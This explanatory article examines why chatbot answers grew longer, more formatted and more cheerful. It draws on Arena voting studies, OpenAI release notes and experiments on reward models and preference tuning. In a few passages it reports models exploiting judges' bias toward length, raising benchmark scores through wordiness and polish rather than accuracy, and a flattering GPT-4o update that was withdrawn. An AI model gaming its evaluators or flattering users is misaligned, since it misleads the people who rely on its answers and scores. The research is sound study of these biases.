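The most detailed study of an assistant's enthusiasm is of Llama 3-70B, which Meta released in April 2024. The model did surprisingly well on Arena, and in May LMArena investigated why by examining its battles against five top-ranked models: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three versions of GPT-4.

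LMArena's researchers noticed that Llama 3 seemed more excited, positive, friendly and conversational than its competitors, and they tested each impression separately. An answer counted as excited if it contained an exclamation mark. GPT-3.5 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on each of the other three traits, and the answer with the higher score in each battle counted as having more of that trait.

Llama 3 generally scored higher than its opponents on all four measures. The measure of excitement was crude, because an answer with one exclamation mark scored the same as an answer with twelve. Longer answers are also more likely to include an exclamation mark, but length probably doesn't explain the result, because in Epoch AI's exam data Llama 3-70B wrote less than Claude 3 Opus or the GPT-4 versions of that period.

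One of LMArena's examples illustrates the difference in tone. A visitor asked for an explanation of entropy using only words that start with "a" or "t". Llama 3 broke the rule immediately by opening with "What an intriguing inquiry!" GPT-4 Turbo also broke the rule, but it went straight into its explanation. The visitor voted for Llama 3.

Another visitor asked for the name for being right until proven wrong. Llama 3 opened with "You're referring to a common phenomenon!" and then listed related ideas. Claude 3 Opus won with an answer that began with two candidate terms, "null hypothesis" and "presumption of innocence".

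All four traits appeared more often in battles that Llama 3 won than in battles it lost. LMArena called the difference relatively small, especially for positivity and friendliness, and said that the influence of these traits needed more study.

The type of question could produce this link even if voters ignored tone. Llama 3 did best on open-ended prompts such as brainstorming and creative writing, with a win rate of around 60% on some of them, and worse on math and coding. Exclamation marks suit stories better than math solutions, so Llama 3's more excited answers would tend to be on prompts where it was already stronger.

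A more basic limitation of the study as evidence of drift is that it compares Llama 3 with rivals from the same few months, not with earlier models. Llama 3's enthusiasm may not have been new in 2024, since Llama 2 already showed signs of it in 2023. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024) compared sympathetic replies that several models wrote to people's posts. Llama 2's replies tended to be casual, with words like "hey" and "totally", and contained more exclamation marks and emojis than the other models' replies. Mistral's model was more inclined to offer condolences.

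### Emojis and enthusiasm in 2025

OpenAI knowingly increased ChatGPT's emoji use at least once. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the January 29, 2025 update made GPT-4o "a bit more enthusiastic in its emoji usage", particularly if the user included emojis too. Vendors rarely announce style changes this plainly. OpenAI doesn't say in the notes how large the increase was, or whether it was a goal of the update or a side effect noticed in testing.

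But eight weeks later, in its March 27 notes, OpenAI reported that early testers thought GPT-4o was slightly more concise and used "fewer markdown hierarchies and emojis". The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced OpenAI's tweet about the same update, which listed "Fewer emojis" alongside improvements in coding and creativity. Again OpenAI gave no figure, so we can't tell whether the March version used fewer emojis than the December 2024 model or only fewer than the February one.

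Other notes are vaguer about warmth. In November 2024 OpenAI described GPT-4o's writing as more natural and more aware of its audience. On April 25, 2025 it said "subtle changes" had made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. That entry did not mention the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw the update four days later.

In August 2024, after announcing an update that users tended to prefer, OpenAI said it would have liked to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing changes in a model's behavior in detail was still a research problem. Its release notes are therefore good evidence that it noticed a change, and of the change's direction, but poor evidence of its size.

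In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *How i can turn off emojis?*, one contributor wrote that many people were seeing more emojis from GPT-4o, even after asking for text only. The contributor also quoted OpenAI's January announcement, so the complaint isn't entirely independent of it. People who liked the emojis also had little reason to start a thread about them.

In another thread, *REMOVE EMOJIS from response and stop wasting token*, a developer complained that outputs had jumped from 1,500 tokens to 14,000 because they contained hundreds of repeated emojis. This sounds like a malfunction rather than an intended style. A few such cases can inflate the average number of emojis per answer, as they can the average length, so the share of answers with at least one emoji is a safer measure.

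When LMArena introduced its tone classifier in April 2025, it remarked that readers may have noticed recent models becoming more emotionally expressive than their predecessors. It named Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick as models with strong stylistic and emotional appeal, and described Claude 3.7 as more subdued. LMArena could have used the classifier to test for a trend by comparing the share of "very positive" answers from older and newer models. It published only the effect of tone and emojis on votes and leaderboard rankings, so its remark about recent models remains a well-informed impression.

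In *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, from the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY, a researcher named Reinhart described finding that one GPT model used present participles about five times as often as people do. The study didn't look at formatting or punctuation, so it neither supports nor undermines the popular belief that subheadings, bold type and emojis give away AI writing. Reinhart also warned that some habits found in earlier versions of ChatGPT had since become less common or disappeared.

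One large count of emojis comes from the Washington Post, which analyzed more than 300,000 ChatGPT messages from June 2024 to July 2025. About 70% of the messages contained at least one emoji, and about a third contained the green check mark, according to *How to detect text which has been written by ChatGPT* from RTÉ, the Irish national broadcaster.

That's far too many to come from a few unusually playful users. The figure makes heavy emoji use by ChatGPT the best-supported part of this story, but a single percentage can't show a rise, and the Post's messages span both the January increase and the March reduction. There is also no matching figure for 2023, or for Claude or Gemini.

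Some users still saw emojis in ChatGPT after the March 2025 update. In PC World's *ChatGPT’s new default model is dialing back the annoying emojis*, published when GPT-5.5 Instant came out in 2026, the writer recalled taking a break from ChatGPT a few months earlier, partly because of its constant emojis, especially in lists.

The Post tracked wording and punctuation over time, so its evidence on them is better than its evidence on emojis. RTÉ reports that ChatGPT used "delve" less and less over the period, while contractions such as "it's" and phrases like "not just X, but Y" became more common. Its use of dashes also continued to increase.

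## Do voters reward long, formatted and cheerful answers?

People who vote on preference leaderboards tend to choose the longer answer. They also favor formatting and a cheerful tone, though less strongly, and emojis make almost no difference. It's less clear why they prefer longer answers, but experiments suggest they mostly like the extra information that usually comes with length, because people tend to reject a longer answer when the extra words add nothing. But they often don't check whether the information is true.

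### Separating style from strength

LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, partly to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high on Arena and Claude so low. The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula predicts each vote from the difference between two models' strengths. Style control adds four terms, one each for length in tokens, headers, lists and bold elements:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

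Each $z$ measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each $\gamma$ is a coefficient for how strongly that feature goes with winning. The fitting procedure estimates the strengths and the coefficients together from the same votes. If the two answers have $f_A$ and $f_B$ of a feature, then

$$z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

LMSYS divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths because a gap of 20 tokens matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The fraction is about 0.33 for the short pair and 0.02 for the long pair. LMSYS then normalizes each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, which makes the coefficients comparable.

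The fraction is less informative for features that many answers lack. If one answer has no headers, the fraction is 1 whether the other has one header or ten, so the regression can't distinguish light from heavy formatting in those battles.

LMSYS fitted the model with all four features, with the Markdown features alone, and with length alone.

| Coefficient | All four | Markdown only | Length only |
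|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If two equally strong models give equally formatted answers, but model A's is one normalized unit longer, the formula gives A a win probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.249})$, or about 56%. On Arena's rating scale, that is equivalent to a lead of $0.249 \times 400/\ln 10$, or about 43 points, nearly as much as the gap between GPT-4's March and June 2023 snapshots. One extra unit of lists is equivalent to about 5 points.

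The number of extra tokens in one unit depends on how much answer lengths vary between opponents. If the standard deviation of the fraction were 0.3, for example, a 650-token answer would be one unit longer than a 350-token answer.

The Markdown coefficients shrink when length is included because longer answers usually contain more headers, bullets and bold type. Even if voters cared only about length, lists would still predict wins in a regression that left length out. Adding length lowers the coefficient for lists by 72%, while adding the Markdown features barely changes the coefficient for length.

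A given model does better when its answer is long relative to its opponent's. The length coefficient doesn't just reflect better models writing more, because the formula already includes each model's strength.

Formatting can still matter a lot for particular models. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th after adjusting for length alone, to 8th after adjusting for Markdown alone, and to 10th after adjusting for both. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 15th with either adjustment alone, and to 18th with both.

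### Cheerfulness and emojis

In April 2025 LMArena added an emoji count and the five tone labels from its Gemini classifier to the same regression. Length remained by far the strongest feature, at 0.238.

In LMArena's raw win rates, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. But very negative answers also did well, beating neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65%. LMArena attributes this to visitors who ask to be roasted and then vote for the model that does it.

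The 64% overstates the effect of cheerfulness because it doesn't adjust for anything else. Very positive answers may be longer, or may come more often from strong models. The regression adjusts for both, and in it "very positive" has a coefficient of 0.0285 and "neutral" has one of −0.0258. With those coefficients, a very positive answer should beat a neutral one 51.4% of the time if they differ by one normalized unit on each label. A single label can amount to more than one unit, especially if it's rare, but even at three units each the win rate is only about 54%.

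The emoji coefficient was −0.0039, less than one rating point per unit. It was −0.0048 when LMArena dropped length and Markdown from the regression but kept tone.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method, comparing the winning and losing answers in 49,865 Arena votes. The winners averaged 192 words and the losers 160. About 18.5% of winners contained an exclamation mark, against 15.8% of losers. GPT-4 preferred emojis when it acted as a judge, but people didn't share that preference.

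These results weaken the claim that public votes caused assistants to use more emojis. According to the regression, adding emojis to otherwise identical answers would not have raised a model's Arena score.

An indirect effect is still possible. LMArena's example of a "very positive" answer opens with two emojis, so the classifier may partly be counting emojis as cheerfulness. In that case, some of the effect attributed to tone would come from emojis. A model trained toward the cheerful answers that voters liked could also learn to use emojis along with the cheerful tone. An average effect near zero could also hide a split between voters who like emojis and voters who dislike them.

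*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) gives some idea of how large the hidden effect could be, although it has no tone labels. It analyzed votes on Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. After adjusting for other formatting, one standard deviation more emojis was associated with 3.5% higher odds of winning. In an even match, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 50.9%. For writing tasks, the odds were 11.5% higher, so emojis may help a little where people want something lively. Emojis don't appear to win many votes on either leaderboard.

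### Later votes, on Arena and elsewhere

Liu used the 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in 2025 to test how well style predicts which answer wins. The regression had 11 features, including word count, bold type, paragraph count and a sycophancy score, but no information about which models were competing. Given a random winning answer and a random losing one, it ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the strongest predictor. More bullets slightly reduced the chance of winning, and the sycophancy score had no detectable effect.

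Liu's regression didn't include model strength, so word count could partly stand in for it. Liu therefore looked separately at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, so much of its apparent effect came from strong models writing more than weak ones. Style as a whole still predicted the winner 58.5% of the time, compared with only 53% for predictions based on which models were competing.

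Liu concluded that formatting decides close matches, but a prediction that is right 58.5% of the time leaves most of the outcome unexplained. Two models with similar overall records can also differ a lot on a particular prompt, and the longer answer may come from the model that has more information on the subject.

Arena's visitors come to compare models, so they might judge answers differently from people who are just using an assistant. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that reduces this problem. Users chat with a model of their choice in Scale's app, which occasionally offers a second answer from another model. Most prompts are everyday questions, small talk or writing requests, and only 12.4% are about coding.

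Length had a large effect there too. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%; the rest were ties. These figures are also unadjusted, so part of the effect may come from better models writing more. When Scale AI adjusted for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, fell from first place to fourth. Adjusting for Markdown raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. o3 often returned plain text through its API, and Scale AI had shown it to users unchanged.

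Users also favored answers that took longer to load, though hardly anyone enjoys waiting. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a delay with deeper thought, but acknowledges that the regression could be missing something else about slow answers. The coefficients for length and bold type could also reflect something the regression leaves out.

The French study is the largest of the recent ones, with about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models. Its formatting results differ somewhat from Arena's. Bold type had the strongest association with winning votes, and much of that association remained after adjustment for other features.

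| Change in odds of winning, per standard deviation | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

In an otherwise even match, 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. In the last column, the coefficient for lists is too small to distinguish from zero.

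Length added 8.3% to the odds in the full model, less than bold type did. This figure probably understates the importance of length, because the model also includes the share of words in an answer that are unique, which automatically falls as answers get longer. Before Zilinskas and colleagues added the language measures, length had a larger coefficient than any formatting feature. They measured feature differences as raw counts instead of fractions, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Arena's.

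The link between length and winning was much stronger for short answers. Below the median length of 691 tokens, an extra standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% above the median. If this pattern is causal, voters gave developers a strong reason to lengthen short answers but only a weak one to lengthen long answers.

Bold type also mattered less in longer conversations. Before adjusting for answer length, it was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 7.4% higher odds when they voted after several. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen more of each model's answers. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

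### Are longer answers simply better?

The main objection to treating these preferences as bias came from Arena itself. When LMSYS introduced style control, it warned that length could be correlated with quality in ways the regression doesn't capture. If voters choose a longer answer because its written-out reasoning led to the right result, they are rewarding accuracy, and style control wrongly discounts some of it.

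In the French study, adjusting for style did not make the ranking agree better with tests that have right and wrong answers, as it should have if the adjustment removed only bias. Compar:IA's raw ranking had a correlation of 0.753 with GPQA Diamond, the science test described earlier. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.741, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.664. The formatting adjustment reduced the correlation with all seven benchmarks that Zilinskas and colleagues checked, though all the differences were small enough to be due to chance. By this rough test, the style that voters like seems to go along with real ability, at least when comparing models.

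Voters may still not notice when a long answer is wrong. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions. Some contained factual errors and some were only half as long. One answer with major errors, about coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji hired 377 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare the answers. They also recruited 20 "experts", who had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not specialists in the topics. Wu and Aji then gave each type of answer a chess-style rating.

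| Type of answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

In the crowd's ratings, a correct answer lost 121 points when its length was halved, but only 66 when it was filled with major errors. That 55-point gap means the crowd would choose the long, badly wrong answer over the short, correct one about 58% of the time. The experts would choose the short, correct one about 69% of the time, but even they preferred a long answer with a minor error to a short one without any.

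The expert ratings are less certain because they come from only 200 comparisons. Individual judgments were inconsistent, and agreement between the crowd and the experts was barely better than chance. But the crowd's results are what one would expect from Arena visitors, who can easily see that an answer is detailed but would have to look up whether it's correct. Correct short answers contained less information, so someone who hasn't noticed the errors in a longer answer may reasonably prefer it.

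Professional expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect of length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing lawyers to compare legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had been instructed to write at an excellent, good or intermediate level. The better version was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons.

To separate the two, they returned to 300 pairs that lawyers had already judged. They kept each excellent answer and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent one. The same lawyers then judged the new pairs and chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

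Yang and colleagues estimate the contribution of length by assuming that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If $Q$ is the advantage from everything else and $L$ is the advantage from length, then

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

The solution is $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. On this estimate, the excellent answer would win 57% of the time at equal length, and about two thirds of its original advantage came with length. The estimate is imprecise, partly because only 12 lawyers took part. The longer versions may also have contained useful analysis that the originals lacked, in which case the lawyers were right to reconsider. Among the original answers, there was no sign that a bigger gap in length won more votes, so the lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer rather than how much longer it was.

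### The same content in a different style

The cleanest test would change an answer's style without changing its content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials of this kind. In September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one, suggesting that leaderboards randomly add or remove formatting in otherwise identical answers and see whether the votes change.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a smaller experiment along these lines. They took questions from Arena and had GPT-4o lengthen an answer while changing nothing else. GPT-4o then shortened the long version, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three paid raters compared each pair, and the majority decided the result. The researchers repeated this with other features, using about 100 pairs for each.

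Raters preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time, whereas Arena voters tend to prefer longer answers, probably because the extra words here were padding. In one example, a sentence saying that exercise helps the heart, builds muscle and reduces stress became a much wordier sentence that made almost the same points. Longer answers on Arena usually add content, such as another example or an extra step, even if the voter didn't ask for it.

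Structure had the opposite result. When GPT-4o restructured an answer, for example as a list, people preferred the new version about nine times in ten. This result and the tiny coefficient for lists on Arena both fit a preference that is common but weak. The raters were comparing two versions of the same answer, so formatting was almost the only thing left to judge, and their instructions told them to pay close attention to "the content and formatting". On Arena the answers also differ in substance, and a list probably matters most when a voter has no better reason to choose.

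The experiment also tested flattery, with questions that expressed an opinion. Raters chose the more agreeable version about half the time, so on average they had no preference. This agrees with Liu's finding that sycophancy didn't predict wins, and suggests that praise alone explains little of the success of cheerful answers. Cheerfulness is different from flattery, because a model can sound excited about a topic without complimenting the person who asked.

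Other studies also found that people prefer longer answers only up to a point. Annotators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) gave longer answers higher scores until repetition became a problem. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual comparison with answers capped at 300 words, people slightly preferred the longer answer, but the preference weakened when the difference in length exceeded 100 words. The researchers suspected that some of the longest answers contained gibberish, since models were weaker in many of the languages tested.

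People can also prefer answers that help them less. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested how well people evaluate a model's answers at three lengths. When the answer was wrong, participants had an estimated 54% chance of rejecting it at medium length, compared with 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. Short answers may give readers too little to check, and long ones may make the mistake harder to find. A developer who lengthened terse answers could therefore make errors easier to catch, but could undo most of that benefit by adding still more text, even while gaining votes.

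## Does preference tuning make answers longer and more formatted?

Preference tuning usually makes answers longer, and it can sharply increase their use of bold type and lists. In Tülu 2, a family of open models with public versions from before and after tuning, the average answer became 15% to 45% longer. The comparisons used for training often have only a slight bias toward longer answers, but training amplifies it. Some models hardly changed, though, and in one experiment answers became shorter after researchers balanced the comparisons for length.

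### From a slight preference to a large change

If $y_w$ is the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ the loser, reward-model training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Length doesn't appear in the loss, but it can affect $r$, because the score can depend on anything in the answer.

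The initial bias toward longer answers can be small. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. A reward model that learned only to recognize the longer answer would do best by scoring it 0.229 higher, because $\sigma(0.229) = 0.557$. This would barely reduce the average loss, from 0.693 for guessing to 0.687.

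RLHF then trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the ideal result:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The starting model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Dividing by a small $\beta$ magnifies every difference in reward, including differences due to length.

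Suppose the starting model writes a long answer 20% of the time and a short one 80% of the time, and their rewards differ only by the 0.229 for length.

| $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds of a long answer rise | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 71% |
| 0.04 | 306 | 99% |

Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 in their main experiments. At that value, a preference for length could in principle make nearly every answer long, even if the longer answer won fewer than six comparisons in ten. Real training stops well before this theoretical result, and real reward models respond to more than length, so the table shows only the direction in which training pushes answer length.

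The DPO loss comes from the same two formulas. Solving the second one for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting that into the reward-model loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

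Length can affect the DPO loss in two ways. The preferred answers may be longer, as before, and the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the same change per token adds up to more in a longer answer. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the total rises by 4 for a 400-token answer and by 2 for a 200-token one. The second effect seems to matter in practice. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a modified loss that is less sensitive to length and produced answers 7.8% to 37.9% shorter than ordinary DPO did.

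### How much of the improvement was length?

Singhal and colleagues tested the RLHF version of this mechanism on 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They used three sets of comparisons: human judgments from WebGPT, upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and RLCD, a set of dialogues in which a model wrote one answer to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
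|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Tokens per answer, before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the third row, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. If the model had learned to write better answers of the same length, rewards within the bins would have risen. On WebGPT there was almost no such gain. The 2% figure is shaky because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few bins contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger penalty, which kept the average answer at 120 tokens, the figure was still only 15%.

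Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. The resulting assistants beat the starting models about as often as those trained by ordinary RLHF. The judges were OpenAI models standing in for people, and they may favor longer answers, but that can't fully explain the wins. On WebGPT, the assistant trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. They suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the assistant from reaching the target length by repeating itself, so it had to learn to be more descriptive.

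On Stack Exchange, the comparisons used for training were the main source of the added length. When Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often, RLHF produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203. The judges preferred these answers to those of the ordinary RLHF model 57% of the time.

Balancing worked less well on other datasets. On RLCD, answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82, and the reward model's scores remained strongly correlated with length. On WebGPT, a reward model trained on balanced pairs picked the answer humans preferred only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and barely better than guessing, so apparently there was little it could learn from the data apart from length. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and that the longer answer had won in most of the pairs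 they learned to predict confidently. Length can therefore dominate the scores even if choosing the longer answer matches human preferences only slightly more often than chance.

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which used Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, also found that RLHF made answers longer. The increase was 34% for Alpaca, a version of Llama tuned to follow instructions, 7% for a more basic Llama, and 2% for BLOOMZ, a multilingual model. Surprisingly, the correlations between reward model scores and length ran in the opposite order, from 0.39 for BLOOMZ down to 0.18 for Alpaca. A reward model's correlation with length on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor predictor of how much training will lengthen an assistant's answers.

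Shen and colleagues also trained Alpaca with a small reward model whose input they had scrambled with noise, so that it could learn little more than length. Alpaca's answers were almost exactly as long as when it was trained with the ordinary reward model. In a separate test on summaries, removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model raised the average length from 51 to 220. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time.

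These experiments are from 2023, and developers have since replaced the models in them. Reward still correlates with length in newer models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.37 for two recent open reward models, based on Llama and built by Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI. Some of this correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be better. Lamparth and colleagues found that penalizing length during RLHF shortened a small Llama model's answers but made it overconfident and less accurate on trivia, so training for reward can encourage other faults when length is penalized.

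### Bold type and lists

It takes even less to teach a reward model to prefer formatting. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used collection in which GPT-4 rated the answers, and removed every example that contained bold type or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained reward models on the mixture and tested them on 200 other pairs that differed only in formatting.

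| Formatted pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

In a dataset of this size, 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.70% is about 500. The preference was easier to learn than it would be from real comparisons, because the added pairs differed only in formatting and no other pair contradicted them. Still, the experiment shows that a few raters who prefer bold headings could noticeably change a reward model, particularly if formatting is otherwise rare in the data.

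Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to train assistants. DPO increased the share of answers with bold type and lists, even with the reward model trained without formatted examples. The increase was larger with online training, in which the assistant repeatedly writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the assistant trains on the scored answers. After one round on 20,000 prompts, its answers were about as formatted as those from ordinary DPO on 60,000, and the formatting increased in later rounds. If an answer with a list scores well, the assistant adds lists more often, so the next round has more lists to reward.

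Judges and reward models do not favor every style feature. Zhang and colleagues also gave existing judges and reward models pairs of answers that differed only in whether they had a given feature. A judge with no preference would choose the version with the feature half the time.

| | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
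| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |

All four models favored bold type, but FsfairX strongly preferred answers without emojis, while Skywork-Critic almost always chose answers with them. Preference tuning could therefore have pushed most developers toward bold type, but its effect on emojis and excitement would have depended on which reward model or judge they used. These models date from 2024, and researchers were still working on the same problems in 2026, when *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* counted characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers to measure what reward models favor.

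### When a model does the judging

For *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) paid about 5 cents for each GPT-4 comparison, against an estimated 75 cents for a human one. The lower price made it practical to use models both to label training data and to test the finished assistant.

Saito and colleagues had a small open model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of them. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 nearly always chose it. The longer answers might have been better, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with human choices in Anthropic's data. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, but it often picked the longer answer even when people had chosen the shorter one.

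A length-bias score of zero means that a judge agrees with people equally often whether they preferred the longer or the shorter answer. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. An assistant trained on labels from these models would therefore learn to prefer length more strongly than the people whose judgments the labels replaced.

AlpacaEval's public scores showed the same bias toward longer answers. The benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition, but *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.3% when told to answer in as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise. The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1's score from 15.7% to 24.4%, above that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4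 at its standard setting.

Their correction fits a regression to the judge's choices, with separate terms for the model, the length and the instruction:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline, $L$ is answer length and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for much less than the first. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. To get the length-controlled score, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and calculate how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

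With this correction, the baseline's score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% under the three prompts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places in the ranking, while Snorkel's preference-tuned version of a Mistral model, which averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight. The models that fell most were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the idea that their training had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, deliberately or not.

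The corrected ranking also correlated more closely with Chatbot Arena's, at 0.98 instead of 0.94. Arena's voters favor long answers too, but GPT-4 probably favored them more, so removing its preference brought the two rankings closer together.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) examined another automatic benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto. The study had the judge rate answers on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness as well as overall. Across models, the style rating had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. However, the judge gave all the ratings together, so its overall assessment may have influenced its style rating.

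Their second experiment avoids that problem. They took the answers of the top-scoring model, changed them all in one way, and measured how far the score fell.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The compression instructions were to keep every factual claim. Compressing an answer that much can also make it hard to read, and the judge may have missed many of the errors. Even so, a developer who relied on this score could have raised it much more by making answers fuller and more polite than by checking facts. Feuer and colleagues describe an 8-billion-parameter model that outranked GPT-4 with wordy, didactic and blandly polite answers.

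More recent judge models differ more in whether they favor length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found that most still favored longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked answers down for added filler. When the shorter answer had lost real content, all five chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. The bias also appears in speech. *AudioJudge* (2025) gave models pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, and every model tended to choose the longer recording.

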